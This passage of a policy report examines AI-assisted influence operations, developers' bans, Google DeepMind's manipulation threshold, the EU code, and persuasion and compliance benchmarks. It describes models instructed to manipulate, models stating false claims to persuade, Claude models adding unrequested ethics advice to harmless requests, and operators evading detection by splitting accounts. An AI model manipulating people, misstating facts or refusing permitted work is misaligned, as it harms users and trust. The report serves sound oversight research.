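Press accounts of the October report don't give dates for the bans, but the operators' activity narrows them down. The Russians used ChatGPT to produce a report that mentioned the Polish politician's response. If that response followed the July 2 article that NPR links to, the Russians still had access to ChatGPT more than a month after emailing the schools. The Iranians' latest article appeared at most eight days before OpenAI published its report. Either OpenAI had banned them only shortly before publishing, or their articles kept appearing after the ban, since an editor could have accepted one weeks earlier.

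The bans therefore came too late to prevent the Peruvian school event and the stories about it, the water scare in Bolivia, the false recruitment story in Ecuador and nearly all of the Iranian articles. The Iranian operators could still place articles after the war started, and they published more often then, when readers were probably most interested in the subject.

OpenAI was not necessarily slow to investigate. It is unclear when either group first used ChatGPT, and the Russians used it mostly to describe their work to a superior, which people usually do afterwards. If OpenAI first learned about the Peruvian emails from a memo about their success, no investigator could have acted on it in time. When operators use a model for office work, its developer gets unusually good evidence about the operation, but much of that evidence arrives after the harm.

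The forged documents and audio scripts offered a better chance to intervene, because the operators needed them before they could act. But such requests are hard to recognize, since a script in which a worried water company employee warns of a shutoff could be for a radio play or an emergency drill. Even if OpenAI suspected correctly, it would have to act very quickly. Once the recording was circulating in La Paz, banning its makers' ChatGPT accounts could not calm anyone, and the government's denial was more useful.

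A ban also leaves most of a front organization in place. The Russians can write their own reports to their superior, as their predecessors did, and they can pay the center's researchers without ChatGPT. Public exposure is a greater threat than the loss of an AI tool, because the center relied on researchers who did not know whom they were working for and could resign if they found out from the news. Editors also need to know which names are false before they can reject the next article. The Burke Institute was less vulnerable to exposure, since most of its supposed experts had never worked for it and could not resign.

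Brandt, who used to direct the US government's center on foreign influence, argues that AI developers should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do, so that other companies, journalists and researchers can act on them. Publishing them quickly would matter just as much. Middle East Monitor could have stopped publishing the fake authors as soon as someone told it who they were, even if OpenAI had left their accounts open to gather more evidence.

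## Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and the EU code

The front operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026 had been running for months, whereas a developer that tests a model before release can act before any operator has it. Google DeepMind runs such a test for persuasion. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its own threshold, it announced one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas.

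### The harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The current version, dated April 17, 2026, has one such level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm that would not have occurred without generative AI.

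The definition covers behavior, which the bus-fare experiment did not measure. It also concerns only people who interact with the model. It would cover a chatbot that talks to voters through a fake persona, but it seems to exclude an article that a model writes and an operator posts, which is how many of the exposed operations used AI.

Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says the level may change significantly. The company gives no figure for "substantially" or for severe harm, so the level is nearly as vague as the "country-wide change agent" in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

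The company sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level as a warning that a model may soon reach it. If a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the level and draw up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the level, but it would first have to develop safeguards, test whether users could get around them, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would then have to approve a general release. The possible safeguards include monitoring and action against accounts, so disrupting influence operations would become part of the case for release, and the company would have to show beforehand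 that this worked well enough.

When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may consider how often people have misused similar models, and disruption reports are a natural source of that information. It may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind can argue that its own model adds little danger. This is logical for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer weaken the threshold for everyone else.

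The framework also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not at the highest level of security. Google DeepMind reasons that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses this argument only to justify a lower level of security, but OpenAI's supporters could use much the same argument for having no persuasion threshold.

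### How Google DeepMind tests its models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people, similar to the bus-fare example. A group of 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also recorded who would sign a petition or give money to a related cause.

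Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the cards did on most measures. It was not significantly better at this than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest improvement. It did use manipulative techniques more often. Google DeepMind judged the results well short of the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. A reader can't tell from the ratio alone whether the model persuaded a large or small share of people. If 20 of every 100 people in the baseline group, who read cards, switch sides, their odds of switching are 20 to 80. Multiplying those odds by 3.6 gives 72 to 80, so about 47 of every 100 people who talk to the model switch. If only 2 in 100 card readers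 switch, the same ratio means that about 7 in 100 people who talk to the model do.

Google DeepMind has not said in these documents what result would trigger an alert. Outsiders know that an odds ratio of 3.6 was too low, but not how much higher it would need to be.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again reported a result below the alert threshold. It acknowledged that tests may not reveal everything a model can do and that malicious users could operate on a larger scale. None of these three results came close to delaying a release, so they do not show how strictly Google would apply the threshold to a model it wanted to sell.

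### Nine experiments in three countries

A much larger set of experiments shows how far the results depend on the topic and the country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read one-sided flashcards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation. In one, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave no such instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

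| Topic | What participants decided | What they could then do | Effect of the model compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition, or give part of their bonus to a campaign group | More changes of belief and more signatures, but no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask for a financial adviser, or stake a bonus on their choice | More changes of belief and more people staking the bonus |
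| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Ask for a health adviser, or spend their bonus on a trial | More people switched preference if the model had instructions to manipulate; no significant difference in actions |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants did not learn this until afterwards. Petitions and bonuses come closer to measuring behavior than a 0-to-100 rating does, but the stakes were still low. European law prohibits certain manipulative AI practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause volunteers such harm. Researchers running any such test therefore have to infer severe harm from mild effects.

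On public policy, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its responses containing manipulative techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase the number of people it persuaded. An operator may therefore gain little by openly asking for manipulation, and a request for honest-sounding arguments is less likely to attract attention. Across the experiments, the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict success, so software that counts them can't replace recruiting thousands of volunteers, though it would be far cheaper.

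Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The Gemini 3 Pro report had relied on British participants to show that the model was below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind would need similar tests in other countries to be confident that the result holds for most of its users.

King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it. Google DeepMind has released the materials needed to run the experiments, so universities can repeat them. Google DeepMind has not yet extended this research to audio, video, images and models that act on their own. These omissions matter because Stop News reached its largest audience with video.

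### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

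Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the code requires every signatory with such a model to assess. It covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through extended conversation. Before putting a new model on the market, the developer must work out how it could contribute to such harm, evaluate it with methods that are at least state of the art, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

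Monitoring alone would probably not satisfy the code, which requires signatories to monitor their models after release as well as evaluate them. The code also asks for measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It allows other criteria only for risks outside its list of four. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the tier requirement. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it has published, since the code lets companies publish summaries.

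The code allows a weak test. It does not specify how many people a model may persuade before the risk becomes unacceptable, and each developer proposes its own risk tiers. Few methods exist for testing manipulation, so the state of the art is currently a low standard. Google DeepMind's published method may raise it, because other developers would have to explain why they had done less.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before any of these duties applied. If the Commission takes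 the code's wording seriously, OpenAI will have to resume some of its persuasion testing for models it sells in Europe.

### What makes a model persuasive

A test needs to check for the things that make models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues studied these in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the changes with those in a control group.

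Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than training, and tailoring arguments to the individual added little. A model that combined the most effective methods moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

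Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later, which is long enough to matter in an election campaign.

The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so some of the claims they presented as facts were false. Akbulut and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, whose experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland also found that models persuaded people through facts and evidence. The evidence on personalization is more mixed. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have defined personalization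 differently.

If persuasion comes mainly from facts, an effective propagandist's requests will look much like a student's requests for evidence, and investigators who search for threats, flattery or appeals to fear may miss them. This finding is also a problem for Google DeepMind's threshold, because the threshold's main measure counts every change of belief, whether the model caused it by honest argument or by trickery.

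Google DeepMind told Gemini to be manipulative but does not describe training a version specifically for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training could increase persuasiveness more than instructions did. This gap in the tests matters less for Gemini, which stays on Google's servers, than for an open-weight model that any operator can retrain.

### Whether models agree to help

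Operators also need a model that will comply with their requests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models from eight providers complied with requests to promote claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Its software collects about a million articles and posts a week, extracts claims that would be harmful if people believed them, and removes those that a fact-check finds true. It selects 50 new claims each week, so developers can't prepare a model for them in advance.

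The researchers gave each claim to each model in four ways, from a bare request for a social media post to a request that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the requests mentioned propaganda or where the claim came from. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers 92.3% of the time on whether a model had complied. A model's integrity score is the percentage of answers in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse.

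| Model | Integrity score | Answers that made the claim more harmful | Compliance with harmless political requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3% | 17.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.2% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.7% | 9.5% | 97% |
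| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 62.2% | 96% |

The Claude models scored high, but they also failed to comply fully with many requests to post about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Haiku, for example, often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Kimi K3 complied more often with requests about harmless claims in general, but its compliance fell to 24% for factually grounded criticism of China. Its provider blocked some of those requests before they reached the model, so part of Kimi K3's high integrity score may come from censorship.

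OpenAI said in 2025 that the rules for how its models behave would help deal with persuasion. The three GPT-5.6 models complied with between 44.5% and 53.6% of the requests, so a propagandist would still get plenty of usable posts. The rules do seem to limit the damage, since GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim worse, and it toned down about a third of the claims.

Gemini 3.6 Flash complied with 63.8% of the requests, more than any of the GPT-5.6 models, although Google has a manipulation threshold and OpenAI does not. Google DeepMind's threshold requires safeguards only for models that approach it, so it does nothing to prevent misuse of a moderately persuasive model that will write whatever an operator wants.

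Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that they measured models' willingness to comply, not the effect on readers. They also tested only English, and they expect models to comply more often in other languages. Each of their requests contained a harmful claim that a model could recognize, whereas many operators in the disruption reports asked for translations or logos. Refusing those requests would have been much harder to justify.

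### From a volunteer to the public

Even a persuasive model that complies with requests can't influence anyone without an audience. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network with up to 100,000 artificial users to follow a campaign from its plans to its effects. Publishing a post has no direct effect in the simulation. The post must become visible to a user, and the user must come across it, before the software estimates whether it changes the user's views. The researchers compare the outcome with a similar run without operators. Because the users are artificial, the results do not measure persuasion among real people. But the separate steps show that a persuasion test starts with somebody who is already paying attention.

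A model's persuasive ability matters more when an operator can start conversations without first attracting followers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model changes the minds of 8% of the people who read its arguments. An operator with 200 genuine readers would persuade 16 of them, or 32 with a model twice as good. Another operator runs 1,000 fake personas, each of which starts 20 private conversations a day for a month, or 600,000 in total. If one in 50 of those conversations lasts long enough for the person to read the model's arguments, the operator would persuade 960 of 12,000 people, or 1,920 with the better model.

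Disruption reports are also weakest on private conversations, which leave no public posts to find or rate. A persuasion test can measure how such conversations affect volunteers, even if nobody has yet used the model this way.

A test can also reveal a sudden improvement before release, such as an odds ratio of 10 instead of 3.6 for Google DeepMind's next model. Investigators who relied on exposed operations would have to wait until operators adopted the model, someone discovered their operations, and enough evidence accumulated to compare those operations with earlier ones.

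But a persuasion test can't identify the people who will misuse a model, or the accounts, money and contacts they already have. The research center in the Dark Clark operation attracted real researchers by paying them, which depended little on a chatbot's skill in argument. Testing a model also would not have uncovered the African freelancers in Meta's report, who relied on local knowledge and paid advertising.

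## What the published cases show together

A persuasion test gives one result for each model, whereas the evidence on disruption comes from many cases, which companies select and describe in their own ways. OpenAI's cases are the easiest to compare because the company has rated most of them on the Breakout Scale since May 2024.

### OpenAI's ratings since May 2024

The table gives each operation's current rating and the date of the report that first rated it. STORM-2035 is an Iranian operation that OpenAI first banned in August 2024, and its rating applies to its later return.

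| Report | Operation | Origin | Main use of the model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixing code, short comments | 1 |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Comments, translated articles | 2 |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Comments, articles, research | 2 |
| May 2024 | IUVM | Iran | Articles and headlines | 2 |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel | Articles, comments, personas | 2 |
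| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Articles and images, later video scripts | 2 (at first 3) |
| October 2024 | Hoax about a Russian bot | Probably United States | The post that spread showed a forged error message | Upper 3 |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | Probably China | Bulk comments for TikTok and X | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | Bulk comments praising the president | 2 |
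| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | Probably China | Posts by fake journalists, messages to possible sources | Low 2 |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | Apparently Russia | German posts about the 2025 election | Upper 2 |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | China | Comments on both sides of American disputes | 2 |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 | Probably Iran | Tweets in English and Spanish | 1 |
| October 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | Probably China | Posts about Southeast Asia and Hong Kong | 2 |
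| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Probably Russia | Long articles about African politics | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Probably Russia | Batches of comments in several languages | Upper 3 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | Probably China | Comments and comic strips | 1 or 2 |
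| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | Probably China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles and pitches to editors | 4 (comments 2) |

One entry is uncertain. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* gives the data center campaign a rating of One, while CyberScoop reported ratings of One and Two for the pair of June 2026 campaigns.

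| Category | May 2024 to October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1 |
| One or Two | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 10 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 2 |
| Four | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

Of the 22 operations, 14 are in Category One or Two and none is in Category Six. The table covers roughly three-quarters of the 30 operations that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had exposed, if OpenAI counts them in the same way. It leaves out the February 2025 report and has no entries after October 8, 2026. It also omits some networks from October 2024, when OpenAI rated four networks that had posted about elections as Category Two. Zero Zeno and STORM-2035 may be among those four, so adding them all could count some operations twice. The Chinese police-linked case is missing because OpenAI did not rate it.

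There can't be an earlier Category Five operation in the gaps, since Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level, but there could be a Category Four. The February 2025 report included the Chinese actor who placed articles in mainstream Latin American outlets, which seems to meet Nimmo's criterion for Category Four.

Six of the eight operations from 2026 are in Category Three or higher, compared with only two of the 14 earlier ones. Operators may have become better at finding audiences, perhaps with the help of better models. But OpenAI may also have changed what it publishes. Its June 2025 report covered six influence operations, four of them in Category Two, whereas its August 2026 report covered one operation and its October 2026 report covered two. If OpenAI still bans networks like High Five but no longer writes about most of them, its published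 ratings would rise even if operations were no more successful.

### What the higher-rated operations had in common

All three Fours placed articles in news outlets or on news websites. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged leader of a Russian cult, after his arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts drew single-digit reactions, much like a Two's. OpenAI rated it a Four because regional Argentine outlets appeared to have published some of its articles. No Bell placed articles in African media under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed.

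OpenAI could not confirm how Trolling Stone's articles had been submitted or accepted, so its rating of Trolling Stone could contain an error like the one in its first rating of Stop News.

Fish Food got no mainstream coverage, but it reached the top of Category Three because it supplied content to accounts that already had followers. It wrote for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. An operator once generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

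This comparison is close to a natural experiment, because the same model wrote both tweets at the same time. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so its followers may also have been more active, or its tweet better. But the wording could hardly have produced most of that gap.

Sneer Review's rating depends on whether its audience was real. Its two TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, and its main X account typically got about 10,000 views per tweet. But one of the videos displayed 199 comments, fewer than the 220 the operators had generated for it with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would lower the rating if most of the likes and views turned out to be fake as well.

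In all these cases, the rating follows the channel more closely than the quality of the text. OpenAI said that the two October 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. An operation that uses an ordinary model can therefore get a high rating, and a low rating doesn't show that the model was unpersuasive.

### Why the ratings don't give a success rate

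In the table, 8 of the 22 influence operations, or 36%, reach Category Three or higher. The share among all influence operations could be much higher or much lower, because the table includes only those that investigators found and the company decided to publish.

Suppose operators use one company's models to run 100 operations in a year, and an operation succeeds if it reaches Category Three. Skilled operators succeed more often and are harder to catch. All the numbers are invented.

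| | Clumsy | Competent | Skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Successful operations | 6 | 15 | 10 | 31 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 20% | 10% | |
| Detected operations | 30 | 6 | 1 | 37 |
| Detected and successful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 100 operations, 31 succeed. The company sees only 37 of the 100, and seven of those, or 19%, succeed. Because it misses 24 of the 31 successes, it could publish everything it knows and still understate the danger.

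Now suppose that the company publishes only notable cases. It writes about all seven successes but only seven of the 30 failures, so half of the published operations are successful, and success looks more common than it is. If the company had published 16 failures instead of seven, the published success rate would have been 30%, which happens to be almost correct.

Four of the eight operations that Anthropic rated in 2026 were in Category Three or higher, a larger share than in OpenAI's table. Selective publication may help explain the difference, although Anthropic also seems to rate more generously. Meta avoids selective publication because it aims to report every network it removes, but it can still miss operations.

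There is some reason to think that more skilled operators are less likely to be detected. Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the data center debate, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. A malware case in OpenAI's June 2025 report shows how a careful user can leave less of a pattern. The developer registered each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and abandoned it. OpenAI caught the developer through its system for detecting cyber abuse, but an influence operator who split up translations in the same way might be harder to catch, because a translated paragraph looks more innocent than code for stealing passwords.

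But serious operators do use hosted models. The main Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for interference in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. Success can also make an operation easier to detect, because it attracts journalists, fact-checkers and rival governments. If outside tips exposed 12 of the 24 successful operations the company missed in the example, the company would know of 49 operations, 19 of them successful. The apparent success rate would then be 39%, higher than the true rate.

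Investigators could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing independent lists. If a company finds 30 operations and outside researchers find 20 that used its models, with 10 on both lists, the company has caught half of the researchers' cases. If it caught the same share of all operations, there would be about 60. The true number is probably higher, because operators who are good at hiding tend to escape both groups. Researchers also often can't tell which company's model wrote a post.

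### Reach and effect

Audience size is a poor measure of success for several of the operations in the table. High Five, a commercial campaign for President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, aimed to flood the comment sections of news stories. It generated several hundred comments for one story that received about 23,000. None of the comments OpenAI found had more than a handful of reactions. But the marketing firm linked to the operation also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign. If those pitches won it another contract, the firm would have succeeded without changing anyone's opinion of Marcos.

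VAGue Focus needed an even smaller audience. Its operators posed as journalists and consultants, and translated offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and to buy classified documents. One official who replied with a document could have done more damage than a million views of the operation's tweets. OpenAI rated only the public posts because it had too little evidence to assess the private approaches.

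Uncle Spam, a Chinese operation, wrote posts both for and against American tariffs, probably to deepen existing divisions. If it made supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed by the same amount, average opinion would not change. A test like the bus-fare experiment, which compares averages, would show no effect unless the researchers also measured how far apart the participants' views had become.

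An operation may also harm a single person. Sneer Review spread a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film, then filled the comments with shocked reactions in English and Urdu. Such a campaign could hurt her even if most viewers doubted the accusation.

### The Talarico video and the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the content of a probably AI-generated video about the Texas Democrat James Talarico. The case did not come to light through a developer's ban. Whether it is an influence operation depends on who made the video and whether they concealed their role.

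The case shows a gap in both disruption reports and persuasion thresholds. The tools were giving the content to people who had asked a question in good faith, so there was no malicious account to ban. A persuasion test would probably miss the problem too, since it doesn't check whether a model can detect fake content it finds online.

The video also weakens the argument that an operation needs followers to do harm. A person who asks an AI tool about a candidate is already paying attention and may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. Nimmo devised his scale before chatbots became common, and it has no rule for repetition by an AI tool. The video might only move from One to Two if the tool counts as another platform, but it would be a Four if the tool counts as a mainstream source repeating it uncritically.

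None of the 2026 operations in OpenAI's table was mainly about a midterm race, so the table provides little evidence about foreign interference in those elections. The closest evidence concerns the political argument over data centers. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that hostility to them was not "organic" and that foreign money might be behind some of it. Linvill called China's work with AI "interesting but not effective", though improving. About four weeks before the vote, DiResta was still unsure whether foreign influence campaigns change public opinion. Linvill's view is based on years of tracking these operators, and it is consistent with the low engagement that OpenAI and outside researchers found. But these assessments concern campaigns that somebody had noticed, and none measured the effect on voters.

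### The four conditions, case by case

#### Seeing the operations that matter

Developers catch some important operations. OpenAI found Dark Clark and Fish Food, which had the highest rating and one of the largest audiences in its table. It uncovered the Burke Institute through the institute's promotional posts, so operators who use a model for only a small part of their work can still expose the rest.

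Other cases weaken the condition. Meta provided the leads for Uncle Spam and No Bell, and its published clues prompted the Stop News investigation. No Bell is one of only four operations rated Category Four or higher, so OpenAI needed help with one of the most successful operations it reported. The No Bell user also had ChatGPT write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and OpenAI could see only its own part of that work. CopyCop, which moved to its own server, routinely reaches Categories Three and Four. A developer can see many operations that use its service, but it can't count on seeing the most successful ones.

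#### Acting in time

OpenAI stopped Zero Zeno's Indian election campaign in less than a day and thought Sneer Review was at an early stage when it cut off access. But it probably banned Helgoland Bite's operators after the German election of February 23, 2025, which they had written about. OpenAI's June report describes disruptions from the three months before publication. Trolling Stone's fake news Pages dated from mid-October 2025, and OpenAI reported the operation in February 2026. By then, Argentine outlets had apparently published its articles. The October 2026 bans came too late to prevent most of the known harm.

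This condition is hard to judge from ratings because a ban can affect them. An operation that OpenAI stops in its first week has no time to reach a newspaper, so it will appear in the table as a One or a Two. Some low ratings may therefore be successes for disruption. Others belong to operations that would have failed anyway, like Stop News, which carried on for another year and still failed. Investigators can't tell the two apart without knowing what would have happened without the ban.

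#### Stopping an operation by banning it

A2Z is the best evidence that disruption works, since its known accounts stayed silent for nearly three months. Several other cases are evidence against this. High Five's operators tried several times to return to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned them. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found that part of Nine—emdash Line kept posting on X after the ban. Stop News returned, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead even though ChatGPT had refused to help plan it.

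STORM-2035 appeared smaller when it returned after being banned. The original operation produced content for X, Instagram and websites, but the returning operators' public comments appeared only on X, where their typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes. The ban may have damaged the operation, but OpenAI noted that the operators also seemed to be keeping their lines of work more separate, so the other parts may have continued in accounts that OpenAI had not found. A ban can teach operators to hide better, in which case a drop in visible activity is weak evidence that the operation has shrunk.

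#### Limited harm from what gets missed

This condition has the least support of the four. If missed operations resembled the detected ones, most of them would have tiny audiences. Linvill and Warren found a network of 686 accounts in American election debates, which shows that a developer's reports can omit a large network, but not that the network changed votes. CopyCop is more worrying because it combines large audiences with models that no developer can monitor.

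An undetected operation that used a model as persuasive as the best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments to hold private conversations with people would be much more dangerous than one that posted cartoons nobody read. OpenAI's table can't show how close the company's current models are to that level of persuasiveness, because almost none of the operations listed tested persuasion on an attentive audience.

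### Using tests and disruption together

Some organizations already connect disruption reports with capability tests. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its safety teams use what they learn from disrupted cyber operations to improve threat models, detection and the behavior of its models. Those lessons can also improve the cyber tests OpenAI still runs on new models, but it no longer requires a persuasion test that lessons from influence operations could improve.

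Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code of practice also combine testing with monitoring. The designs that follow are this report's analysis. They build on these arrangements, but none of these organizations proposed them.

One design would use a high Breakout rating to trigger new tests. If an operation reached Category Four, the developer would have to find out what its model had contributed and test whether its current and next models could make the same contribution more effectively. After Bogus Bylines, for example, testers could send articles written with and without the model to editors who had agreed to take part, without telling them which were which. If editors accepted 8 of 100 articles written without the model and 24 of 100 written with it, the developer would know that the model made this method three times as effective. It could then add safeguards before releasing a more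 effective model.

Such a rule would impose only a small burden, since by the ratings in the table it would have taken effect twice, after the reports of February and October 2026. It would still take effect only after an operation had succeeded. The company would also have a reason to rate a borderline Four as a Three, so an independent body would have to assign the rating or at least review it.

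A test result could also determine how much monitoring a model needs. If a new model was no more persuasive than its predecessor, the developer might release it under the usual monitoring. If it persuaded twice as many people, the developer would have to show before release that it could detect a stated share of covert campaigns within a stated time. The developer could also limit the model to known customers for the first few months. OpenAI already applies this kind of rule to its tracked categories, and this approach would extend it to persuasion.

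To show that, the company would need to know its detection rate, which it can't calculate from a list of the operators it caught. It could measure the rate by hiring outsiders to imitate influence operations on its service without warning its investigators. Suppose the outsiders run 20 clumsy operations and 20 careful ones, and the investigators catch 18 of the clumsy ones and 5 of the careful ones, for detection rates of 90% and 25%. If the same investigators had caught 9 clumsy and 5 careful real operations that year, the best estimate would be that there were 10 clumsy and 20 careful ones, so the investigators would have missed about 16.

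The estimate would be rough, because 20 trials are few and real operators may behave differently from hired ones. Investigators also often rely on public posts to confirm a case, and the imitators could not post deceptive material in public, but they could post to a closed copy of a social network. Even a rough figure would help the company see whether it was missing mainly the careful operators, who are the most likely to benefit from a more persuasive model.
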